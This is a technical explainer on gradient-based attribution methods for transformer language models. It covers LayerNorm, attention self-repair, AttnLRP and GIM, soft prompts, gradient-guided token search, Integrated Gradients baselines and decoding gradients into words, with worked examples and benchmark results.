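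∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_{k≠j} s_k (g_j − g_k)

The gradient on an attention score therefore depends on differences in what the positions contribute. If the positions that receive most of the attention all contribute the same thing, the gradient is close to zero.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. In their example, a head has attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If z is that output, each g_j equals the value V_j, and the gradient on the first score is

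0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0

The gradient on the second score is 0 for the same reason. Removing either score shifts its weight to the other position, which holds the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both shifts all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. In a real model no softmax weight is exactly zero, so the gradients are tiny but not zero. For example, with scores of 10, 10 and 0, the gradient on each of the first two is about 0.00001.

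The function 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) saturates in the same way. A small change to both scores together doesn't reveal their effect either, and only a large change to both does.

In such cases, the gradient still reaches a token's embedding through the values, but the influence that runs through queries and keys disappears. In the example, the derivative of the output with respect to each of the first two values is 0.5. Suppose a prompt mentions France twice, and the word "capital" affects the answer partly by making a head attend to a country. If the head splits its attention between two nearly identical copies of "France", the gradient on "capital" will omit most of that effect.

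Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they gave to language models, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. They considered only heads that put an especially influential weight on some token, and counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and their g values varied by less than 10%. The derivation guarantees small gradients in cases selected this way, so the experiment shows only how often they occur. The counts depend on these thresholds and on text length, and they don't measure how much of a typical token's influence the gradient misses.

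### Why Gradient × Input can vanish after a normalisation

Suppose that a model's output stays the same when someone multiplies an embedding x by any positive number λ, so that f(λx) = f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and setting λ = 1 gives

x · ∇f(x) = 0

The left side is Gradient × Input, so the token gets a score of zero however much the model depends on it.

For example, the function f(x) = 5x₁/‖x‖ divides a two-number embedding by its length and multiplies the first coordinate by 5. At x = (3, 4), the output is 3 and the gradient is (0.64, −0.48). The dot product of x and the gradient is 3 × 0.64 − 4 × 0.48 = 0. The gradient is correct, since stretching the embedding doesn't change the output. The error comes from using the gradient to estimate the effect of setting the embedding to zero, where the output does change.

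Halving the length of x doubles the gradient but leaves the output unchanged, because ∇f(λx) = ∇f(x)/λ. Raw saliency can therefore rank a token higher just because its embedding is shorter.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the exact version for LayerNorm, including ε. They added up coordinate × derivative over the vector that enters the normalisation and over the vector that leaves it, and found

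total before = (1 − Var(x) / (Var(x) + ε)) × total after

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only a millionth of the total remains. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline still satisfies completeness in theory, but a numerical approximation can easily miss the part of the path where most of the output change occurs. If the output is proportional to the normalised vector, it barely changes until the embedding has shrunk to a few thousandths of its original size. In that case, averaging the gradient at the midpoints of 20 equal steps recovers about 0.3% of the total change.

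Ali and colleagues propose treating the divisor in the normalisation as a constant during the backward pass. In the toy function, this holds ‖x‖ at 5 and gives a "frozen" gradient of (1, 0). The table compares the frozen gradient's predictions with those of the true gradient.

| Embedding moves from (3, 4) to | True change in output | True gradient predicts | Frozen gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
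| (0, 0) | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| (3, 0) | +2 | +1.92 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | +1 | +1.12 | +1 |

(The first row uses 0 as the output at zero, which ε ensures in a real model.) Freezing corrects the estimate for setting the embedding to zero and for replacing it with one of the same length, but makes the estimate worse for the other two changes.

### Which models this affects

Gradient × Input vanishes at the embedding itself only if the model normalises the embedding before doing anything else with it. ModernBERT, a model for classifying and searching text, does this. It has a LayerNorm directly after the embedding layer and, to avoid repetition, omits the one at the start of the first attention layer (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024, *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*). It also encodes word order by rotating queries and keys, so it adds no position vector to the embedding before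 the normalisation. Gradient × Input at ModernBERT's token embeddings is therefore almost exactly zero for every token and every output. Adding a constant to every coordinate also leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, so by the same argument the gradient's coordinates sum to zero. Their mean, one of the summaries used for language models, is therefore useless too.

Llama-type models are different. According to *LLaMA* (2023), they normalise the input of each sub-layer, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the general form of this design, which most large language models use:

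output = F(LNorm(input)) + input

The second term carries the embedding forward without normalising it. Doubling the embedding doubles this term but leaves F(LNorm(input)) the same, so their proportions in the sum passed to the next layer change, and the model's output can change too. Gradient × Input therefore need not be zero, though it will still be small if the layers add vectors much larger than the embedding, because the embedding's scale then has little effect on the sum. It is exactly zero again deeper in the network because models of this design normalise once more before the final prediction, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes.

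Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the Gradient × Input scores with the model's output for a film-review classifier and a handwritten-digit classifier. The two disagreed badly, and on the digits they were almost anticorrelated. The ranking of the scores was still informative. To test it, they started from a review made of blank tokens, restored the real words in order of score, and measured how quickly the correct prediction recovered, with higher numbers meaning faster recovery. On the SST-2 reviews, plain Gradient × Input got 0.847, compared with 0.664 for a random order. Freezing the normalisation raised the Gradient × Input result to 0.907, and freezing the attention weights as well raised it only to 0.908.

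### Why products count double

In a transformer, a token's vector often appears on both sides of a multiplication. Edin and colleagues give an example with single numbers. Let X = 3, let the query be Q = 4X = 12 and the key be K = 5X = 15, and let the attention score be A = QK = 180. Setting X to zero lowers the score by 180. By the product rule, the gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so Gradient × Input estimates a fall of 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change. It adds the effect of X through the query, with the key held fixed, to the effect through the key, with the query held fixed.

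Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions shows how normalisation affects Gradient × Input. If multiplying the input by λ multiplies the output by λⁿ, then x · ∇f(x) = n·f(x), so the attributions sum to n times the output. Normalisation has n = 0, so its attributions sum to zero. A linear layer without a bias has n = 1, so its attributions sum to the output. A product of two such linear functions of the same input has n = 2, so its attributions sum to twice the output.

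Edin and colleagues correct this by dividing the gradient by two at each product, which gives the true 180. But the original gradient was the correct slope, so halving it makes estimates for small changes worse. If X falls from 3 to 2.9, the score falls by 11.8. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 12, and the halved one predicts 6. If X rises from 3 to 6, the score rises by 540. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 360, and the halved one predicts 180. The halved gradient is exact when X is replaced with zero, but not for most other replacements.

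Attention combines this problem with the softmax. Ali and colleagues proved that the total for a head's inputs exceeds the total for its outputs by a term proportional to twice the covariance between the scores and the token vectors, when both average to zero under the attention weights. One copy of the covariance comes from the keys and the other from the queries. The term can be negative, so some heads receive too much credit and others too little. To remove it, they treated the attention weights as constants, but this also discards all influence through queries and keys. In the "capital" example, "capital" would get no credit for directing attention to "France".

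### Two ways of repairing the backward pass

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) kept the route through queries and keys. Its method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. The method freezes the normalisation, splits the credit for a product equally between the two factors, and uses the softmax's ordinary derivative at the actual scores, so self-repair still affects it.

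When credit for a product is split equally between its two factors, the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers get 6, 6 and 12 of the total of 24, but if it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. The paper also compares two versions of a small attention network without softmax, which have the same weights and outputs but multiply in a different order. Their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79. An ordinary gradient would be the same for both versions, because it depends only on the function. In standard attention the softmax fixes the order, so the ambiguity doesn't arise in the same form, but dividing credit equally at each step is still a convention.

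Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), also freezes the normalisation and halves gradients at products. To account for self-repair, it recomputes the softmax during the backward pass with all scores divided by a temperature of 2. This flattens the attention weights, so positions that had almost no weight contribute more to the sum and the differences g_j − g_k no longer all cancel. With scores of 10, 10 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the gradient on each of the first two scores grows roughly a hundredfold, to around 0.001, which is still far below the change of 1 caused by removing both high-scoring positions.

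| | Attention weights | Normalisation | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Frozen | Frozen | Avoided in attention by freezing the weights |
| AttnLRP | Ordinary softmax derivative | Frozen | Credit split equally |
| GIM | Softmax derivative at temperature 2 | Frozen | Gradient halved |

None of these methods accounts for everything that affects the totals. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions of relevance propagation for transformers still fail to conserve total relevance because they ignore the encoding of word order.

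### How well the repaired gradients do

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2-7B by replacing tokens from the highest score down, then from the lowest score up, and comparing the effects. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia, a random order scored −0.07, plain Gradient × Input 0.18, SmoothGrad −2.22, Integrated Gradients 4.05 and AttnLRP 10.93. Plain Gradient × Input did much better at finding the answer to a question inside a passage. With Mixtral 8x7b, its top-scoring token was in the correct answer 56% of the time, compared with 3% for random scores and 96% for AttnLRP.

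Edin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on seven models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used six datasets, which cover yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), fact checking (FEVER and SciFact), hate speech (HateXplain) and the sentiment of film reviews and Twitter posts. They measured comprehensiveness, which is the average drop in output as the highest-scoring tokens are replaced, and sufficiency, which is the same for the lowest-scoring tokens. The table shows some of the comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better.

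| Dataset and model | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Llama-3.2 1B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| BoolQ, Gemma-2 9B | 0.00 | 0.20 | not run | 0.43 |
| Film reviews, Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| FEVER, Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| FEVER, Gemma-2 2B | 0.03 | 0.47 | not run | 0.42 |
| Twitter, Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

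GIM beat plain Gradient × Input on comprehensiveness in 41 of the 42 model-dataset combinations, often by a wide margin. Gradient × Input led by 0.01 in the remaining one, the last row of the table.

The results against AttnLRP were much closer. Of the 30 combinations in which both methods ran, GIM had the higher comprehensiveness in 17, AttnLRP in 9, and they tied in 4. On sufficiency, GIM did better in 21, worse in 5 and tied in 4. Many of these differences are smaller than the standard deviations that Edin and colleagues report. They also chose the temperature of 2 using results for Gemma-2 2B on FEVER and HateXplain, two of the combinations in the test.

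Edin and colleagues removed the repairs one at a time on five of the models to find out which mattered. These are some of the comprehensiveness scores.

| Dataset and model | Full GIM | Without freezing | Without halving | Without the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Llama-3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews, Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| FEVER, Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
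| HateXplain, Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Halving at products mattered most, and removing it lowered comprehensiveness in all 30 combinations. Removing the freeze lowered comprehensiveness in 22, but raised it on five of the six datasets for Qwen-2.5 3B. Removing the temperature, which addresses self-repair, made the least difference, with comprehensiveness falling in 17 combinations and rising in 9, usually by a few hundredths. Correcting for self-repair in this way therefore changes the ranking of input tokens only a little, though self-repair itself may be everywhere.

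The temperature also accounts for several of AttnLRP's wins. The removal study covers seven of the nine combinations in which AttnLRP had the higher comprehensiveness. In five of those seven, GIM without the temperature scored no more than 0.01 below AttnLRP. For FEVER on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, for example, it scored 0.62 against AttnLRP's 0.61.

The repairs work much better together than alone. Freezing the normalisation alone lowered the plain gradient's score for HateXplain on Qwen-2.5 3B from 0.53 to 0.18. Euler's rule suggests that this happens because an ordinary normalisation resets n to 0 but a frozen one preserves it, so double counting in one layer multiplies the double counting in the next. Without halving at each product, ten such products in a row would inflate the total by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

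Edin and colleagues developed GIM mainly to find the internal components responsible for a behaviour. On a public benchmark for this task, it averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for the same procedure with ordinary gradients. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) has since reached 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, where the runner-up has 1.95. Its method learns which components to keep by running the model with many subsets of them switched off. It uses gradients to train that choice rather than taking a single gradient as the answer.

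### One change at a time, or many at once

Whether these repairs improve an attribution depends on what it should estimate. Changing one attention score at a time misses scores that compensate for each other, so GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several together.

A different test measures the effect of removing a single token and rerunning the model. With this test, You and colleagues reached a different verdict on AttnLRP. On short film reviews with BERT, an older language model, scores from the method of Ali and colleagues had a correlation of 0.52 with the effects of single removals, compared with only 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The correlation for Integrated Gradients was close to zero on both.

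In the same experiment, You and colleagues also ranked tokens by the measured effect of removing each one alone, then removed them cumulatively. On the longer reviews, the gap between removing the least and the most important tokens first was 3.14 for this ranking and 6.36 for AttnLRP. Even exact measurements of single removals were a poor guide to the effect of removing many tokens at once, so the two targets differ. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also come from cumulative removal, so the tests by Edin and colleagues favour methods that try to estimate joint effects.

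Edin and colleagues acknowledge that an attribution should estimate the joint effect of interacting attention scores only if a change to the input would alter several of them. Otherwise, it should estimate the individual effect. Because the number of routes from an early layer to a late one grows exponentially with depth, GIM assumes that every change alters all the interacting scores, an assumption they call naive. Halving the gradient at products is similarly crude, since a component may affect the query far more than the key.

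The ordinary gradient answers the nudge question exactly, and freezing, halving or flattening it makes the answer wrong. The repaired gradients are better seen as estimates for the replacement question, which combine the network's local derivatives with knowledge of how a transformer is built. Their success is good evidence that those derivatives contain information about which tokens matter, and that multiplying an embedding by its plain gradient often fails to extract it.

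## Experiments that move through embedding space

Attribution scores reduce the gradient on each embedding to a single number and discard its direction. If that direction is meaningful, following it away from one word might lead to another. In experiments, following the gradient is very effective at changing a model's prediction, but the resulting embeddings rarely match a sensible word.

### From "dog" to "horse"

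In 2025, an experimenter tried to change ModernBERT-large's prediction from "dog" to "horse" by adjusting its input embeddings. The model fills the blank in "The animal that says bark is a ___" with "dog", and with "horse" when "neigh" replaces "bark". The experimenter took the probabilities from the "neigh" prompt as a target and computed the cross-entropy, an error measure that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target. The gradient of this error on the "bark" prompt's embeddings shows how to adjust each word's embedding to shift the prediction to "horse".

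The longest gradients were reportedly on "says", "dog" and "animal". ("Dog" isn't in the prompt, so this may be a mistake for "bark".) To interpret the gradients' directions, the experimenter compared each gradient with every embedding in the vocabulary by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The experimenter hoped to find "neigh" among the best matches, but it wasn't there. Comparing the gradients with the vectors from "bark" to each token gave the same list.

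The second comparison was almost bound to agree with the first, because both depend mainly on g·e_v. The dot product of the gradient g with the step from token u to token v is g·e_v − g·e_u, and g·e_u is almost zero in ModernBERT because the model normalises its embeddings first. The sign may also be wrong. A search for helpful replacements should use the negative of the error's gradient, but the experimenter described the gradient itself as pointing towards lower error.

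The experimenter then followed the gradients for many steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, and the error quickly fell to almost zero. After 500 steps the embedding of "bark" had moved about 0.8, roughly a third of the 2.5 separating "bark" from "neigh". After 10,000 steps its nearest token was still "bark". But it had moved more directly towards "neigh" than towards any other token in the vocabulary, with a cosine of about 0.3.

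Over 64 examples, the error again approached zero while the embeddings moved a short distance and levelled off. The experimenter called "bark" contrived and something of an outlier. A further test started from random points, drawn from an ellipsoid fitted to the model's vocabulary, instead of real embeddings. The error still fell to almost zero every time, and no embedding moved far enough to change its nearest token.

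Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results. Across 64 random starting sequences, the average KL divergence from the "neigh" prompt's probabilities (zero for a perfect match) fell below 0.01 in under 1,000 steps. Nearly every coordinate moved by less than 0.02. This time the nearest tokens did change, though only to nonsense, which puzzled the experimenter because the embeddings had moved so little. One possible reason is that a random point in a space with thousands of dimensions is about equally far from many tokens, so a small move can change which is nearest. Small changes also add up across coordinates, since moving each of the 2,048 coordinates by 0.02 gives a total distance of 0.9.

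The experimenter concluded that solutions lie close to every starting point and that almost none correspond to readable text. This is plausible, since the optimiser can adjust 10,240 numbers for a ten-token prompt in ModernBERT-large and has to match only one set of probabilities. But this doesn't imply that the gradient directions are meaningless.

### What a cosine of 0.3 means

In 1,024 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is well above what chance would typically produce, although the same 73-degree angle would seem like a poor match in three dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in 1,024 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 1/√1024, or about 0.03, and even the best match among 50,000 random directions would typically reach only about 0.13. The result is more striking because the experimenter was looking for "neigh" in particular, and it came first in the whole vocabulary.

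The standard is too low because real embeddings aren't spread evenly in all directions. The steps from "bark" to other tokens are also related, since they share a starting point. If embeddings were equally long and mutually perpendicular, any two such steps would have a cosine of 0.5. Any movement away from "bark" would then tend to raise the cosine with the step to every other token. This affects the size of the cosine more than the ranking, but ranking first in one hand-picked example is still weak evidence. A better test would be to choose many word pairs in advance and count how often the expected word ranks first.

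*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) provides another comparison, using new tokens trained to control a model's behaviour. A token trained to make the model answer in French had a cosine of 0.44–0.52 with the nearest language name, while a best match of 0.09–0.10 for another token counted as nearly random. The comparison is loose because the French token started from the embeddings of its own instruction, and because these cosines compare positions rather than movements.

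A low cosine is also compatible with a large effect. Suppose the output responds only to movement in the direction "bark" took, in proportion to the distance. The optimiser moved "bark" by 0.8 in that direction. Replacing it with "neigh" would move it almost as far in the same direction, by 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. The rest of the step to "neigh" would have no effect on this prediction, so the optimiser wouldn't take it. The calculation is crude, since the other embeddings moved too and a transformer isn't linear, but it shows how a gradient could contain what distinguishes "neigh" from "bark" and still not lead anywhere near "neigh".

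Adam complicates this further, because it divides each coordinate's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step, every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by about the same amount, whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient's coordinates follow a normal distribution, the cosine between this first step and the direction of steepest descent is about 0.8. The experimenter found that movement was spread evenly over all the tokens. Adam would tend to produce this result even if a few tokens had much longer gradients, as they did in the "bark" prompt. Plain gradient descent would have been a better test of what the gradients contain.

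Whether the optimiser finds readable text also depends on how tightly the target restricts the input. *Sentence Representation with Language Models* starts from random noise and tries to match a network's full output for a known sentence. With a small untrained network that loses almost no information about its input, gradient descent recovered "This is a prompt sentence." exactly within 60 steps. It could also recover "The sky is blue." through one untrained GPT-2 block, though it often needed more than 1,000 steps. Through all 12 untrained blocks, it found nonsense such as "coastline DVDs isIGHTweak", which led to the same next token as the original sentence. Gradients can therefore lead to readable text when few other inputs fit the target. Depth alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because a single *trained* block produced only gibberish, even after removing the output layer made the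 optimisation more than a hundred times faster.

### Prompts that work and decode to something else

Researchers also move through embedding space to adapt a model to a new task. They put a few adjustable vectors, called a continuous or "soft" prompt, in front of the input and train only those, keeping the model's weights fixed. The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest.

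Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this can mislead. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, with a penalty for moving away from a chosen text. The 62 texts were unrelated to the tasks; half were instructions for other tasks and half were random sentences from a large collection. The table compares the accuracy of prompts trained with and without the penalty.

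| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy near unrelated text | Overlap with that text after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 96% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86% |

One prompt decoded perfectly to a line of C++ code, yet the model using it still sorted film reviews into five classes with 50.5% accuracy. Prompts that decoded to a correct description of their task lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, compared with 1.5% for prompts that decoded to unrelated text. This mismatch between decoded text and task was stronger in larger models, although four-token prompts were harder to make decode to a chosen text.

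Khashabi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of nearest-token decoding. Every point in the region of embedding space nearest to a token decodes to that token, but a deep network can respond very differently to points within the region. In the "dog" experiment, decoding the moved embedding as "bark" discards the change that made the model answer "horse".

They also argue that gradients alone may not be enough to work backwards from a model's output to a meaningful input. Their experiment supports this for methods that follow gradients freely and then pick the nearest tokens. Every search began at the chosen text and was penalized for moving away from it, so the experiment doesn't show that soft prompts naturally drift towards unrelated text. It also doesn't test the direction of a single gradient.

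Prompts trained without such a penalty are usually unreadable too. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), replacing their vectors with the nearest tokens produces gibberish and eliminates the entire performance gain. Researchers have since tried asking a model to describe a soft prompt's effect in words, but no dedicated translator model does this reliably yet, according to *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026).

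*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) provides a counterexample from models that handle both images and text. When an object's name was removed from the query, trained vectors had to stand in for it, and the image patches nearest to those vectors showed the object. When the name stayed in the query, the vectors matched no such patches and acted more like general instructions. Replacing the trained vectors with their nearest text tokens or image patches kept most of the improvement. Nearest neighbours can therefore be informative, particularly when a vector has to carry a specific meaning missing from the rest of the input.

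### Using gradients to choose real tokens

A search can also avoid unreadable points by staying on real tokens and using the gradient g only to choose each replacement. The first-order estimate for swapping token u for token v is (e_v − e_u) · g. Since e_u · g is the same for every candidate, one backward pass is enough to rank the whole vocabulary by e_v · g.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used gradients to find "trigger" words that make a model do a task without retraining. At each step, they estimated how much every possible replacement for one trigger word would raise the probability of the correct labels. They then ran the model with each of the top 10 or 100 candidates on a separate batch of examples and kept the best one. This second stage is necessary because swapping a word is a large jump in embedding space, and the gradient describes only the effect of small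 moves from the original word's embedding.

With these triggers, RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. For BERT the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. The best template for RoBERTa put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each review. Restricting the search to the vocabulary produces real words, but the prompt is no easier to understand. The accuracy figures reflect the whole search, including the reruns, so they don't measure how good the gradient's shortlist was.

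Greedy Coordinate Gradient (2023) relies on the gradient even less. As *ADAPT* (2026) describes it, the method represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, and differentiates with respect to this list. By the chain rule, this gives e_v · g for every token v at once. The method then picks random replacements from the tokens with the best estimates and reruns the model on each resulting prompt to measure the true error. *ADAPT* points out that this approach assumes the gradient can predict the effect of a discrete swap. The assumption only has to hold on average, because the reruns filter out bad suggestions. An attribution map based on a single gradient is not checked this way.

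### Baselines and paths for text

Integrated Gradients replaces this jump with a path from a baseline. This is a problem for text because there is no obvious embedding for "no word", and the points between two embeddings don't correspond to any word.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that every gradient attribution has a baseline, even when researchers don't mention it. They defend black images as the natural baseline for vision because people and models both interpret images through pixel values that start at zero. A zero vector has no comparable meaning among word embeddings, and it could lie close to a real word. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, raised the same concern about the padding token, which the model never learns to interpret. He suggested the mask token instead, since models such as BERT learn during training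 that it stands for a missing word.

Most current chatbots predict text from left to right and are trained without a mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that zero vectors and padding are therefore unfamiliar inputs to these models, which haven't learned to treat them as missing information. It instead uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position, and takes the mask as its baseline. Both ends of the path from baseline to input are then familiar to the model, but the points between them are not, because training replaces tokens with masks without blending the two.

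The unfamiliar points matter most near the baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares single gradients with gradients averaged along a path in language models. It finds that gradients are very large early in the path, where embeddings are small, and that these dominate the average. Normalisation helps to explain this, since gradients through it grow as embeddings shrink. The paper concludes that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for large language models. The flat paths that Pramanik and colleagues describe produce scores close to zero instead, and they occur in smooth networks as well as ReLU networks.

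Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bent the path to pass close to real words. Their method picks a nearby "anchor" word and adjusts its embedding until every coordinate lies between the baseline's value and the original word's. The adjusted embedding becomes a point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) proposed choosing anchors near evenly spaced points on the straight line.

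The adjusted points still aren't words, but they are closer to them. For DistilBERT on film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. Sanyal and Ren reported better attributions in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Enguehard repeated the comparison with a mask baseline and got the reverse. The table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better) on the SST-2 reviews.

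| Model | Straight path, padding | Bent path, padding | Straight path, mask | Bent path, mask | One word at a time, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.248 | 0.310 | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| BERT | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |

The padding results come from Sanyal and Ren and the mask results from Enguehard. Their set-ups differed somewhat, so it is safer to compare methods within each paper. For BERT, plain Gradient × Input scored 0.168 in one paper and 0.092 in the other, even though it uses neither token. With the mask baseline, the straight path beat the bent one on comprehensiveness in all nine combinations. Enguehard also tested padding and found that switching to the mask greatly improved ordinary Integrated Gradients. The choice of baseline seems to matter more than how close the path comes to real words.

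The last column of the table shows results for Enguehard's own method, Sequential Integrated Gradients. Ordinary Integrated Gradients moves every word away from the baseline at once, so halfway along the path the model receives a sentence in which every word is a mixture of the baseline and its real embedding. Enguehard moves one word at a time between the mask and its real embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence intact. This raised comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations.

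Completeness makes this result less of a success for gradients than it seems. For each word i, the scores of its coordinates add up to

f(x) − f(x with word i masked)

apart from the approximation error and a rescaling that is the same for every word. Anyone can compute this difference exactly by masking the word and running the model again. A 25-word review needs 26 runs for this, while the sequential method with 50 steps per word needs 1,250 gradients to approximate the same numbers. The gradients still show how a word's score is divided among its coordinates, but the ranking of the words requires no gradient at all.

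### Decoding gradients into words

The direction of a gradient can be much easier to read inside the network than at its input. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, studied the gradients that would teach a model a new fact. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "Obama grew up in" with "Paris" as the desired answer, and computed the gradient of the error with respect to the weights of its feed-forward layers. (These are the parts of a transformer that process each position separately.)

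The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of products, one for each token in the prompt. Each product combines the matrix's input vector x_i with a vector δ_i, the derivative of the error with respect to the matrix's output. Katz and colleagues decoded the δ_i for the second matrix in each feed-forward layer by multiplying them with the model's output vectors, as the model does with its final hidden state to make a prediction. These δ_i are gradients on hidden activations rather than on input embeddings.

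The result was "Paris" across most layers, and other vectors decoded to related words such as "Macron", the French president's name. The same pattern appeared across 100 facts in GPT-2 and Llama 2-7B, with the target generally among the *least* probable tokens. The sign is negative because training moves the weights against the gradient.

Simple algebra accounts for much of this. If d_k is the output vector of token k, p_k is its probability and t is the target, then, ignoring the final normalisation, the gradient on the last hidden vector is

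Σ_k p_k d_k − d_t

If the target is "Paris" and the model gives "Paris" 10%, "Rome" 70% and "London" 20%, the gradient at the final layer is −0.9 times the vector for "Paris", plus 0.7 times the vector for "Rome" and 0.2 times the vector for "London". The target's coefficient is always at least as large in magnitude as any other token's. The transformer's skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, carry a copy of this gradient back to earlier layers at the same position. "Paris" appears in the gradient because the researchers chose it as the target, so its presence reveals little about what the model had learned.

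The related words also have a simpler explanation, though they could reveal more. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) examines how the error signal changes as it passes back through the output layer, which has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. The true token kept the strongest coefficient in every example, but the signal for the other tokens was distorted. When the correct next token was "May", some of the signal went to "Mayhem" and "Maya", and when it was "1907", other years close to it had the next-highest values. Similarly, "Macron" could turn up simply because its output vector resembles that of "Paris".

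Two results from Katz and colleagues go beyond the algebra. The longest vectors were on the subject of the sentence in the early layers and on the last token about a quarter to halfway through the network, which suggests where the model would store the new fact. The team also edited facts without computing a gradient, by adding the target's output vector to a single weight matrix in proportion to the layer's input. These edits changed the answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as leading methods, so the decoded direction evidently has the effect its label suggests. On paraphrases, the edits worked less well than one of those methods, ROME.

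Katz and colleagues found gradients in the earliest layers the hardest to decode, and they say it is unclear whether those layers use the same "embedding space" as later ones. An input gradient has passed through all of those early layers, so their success in decoding gradients from later layers is compatible with the failure to find "neigh" at the input.

### A linear map that holds for one prompt

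Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), does differentiate with respect to the input embeddings, but only after changing what counts as a variable. He treats the normalisation divisors, the attention weights and the nonlinear part of each activation function as constants. The first two are the same changes that Ali and colleagues made. With everything frozen, the remaining computation is linear. Its derivative, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, consists of one matrix J_i for each token, and

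y = Σ_i J_i x_i

where y is the vector from which the model makes its prediction. In double precision, the match is accurate to about thirteen decimal places. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the embeddings in the same way, comes nowhere near y.

The activation function Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x) illustrates the effect of freezing. At x = 2, its output is 1.76. With the sigmoid frozen at 0.881, the slope is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the output exactly. The true slope is 1.09, which gives 2.18 when multiplied by 2. But if x increases to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, which the true slope predicts almost perfectly, while the frozen slope predicts a rise of only 0.088.

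The accuracy therefore follows from the method and doesn't show that language models are nearly linear. The matrices also aren't unique. Llama's feed-forward layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and Golden freezes one of them. Freezing the other one and the sigmoid instead would give different matrices that reproduce y just as exactly.

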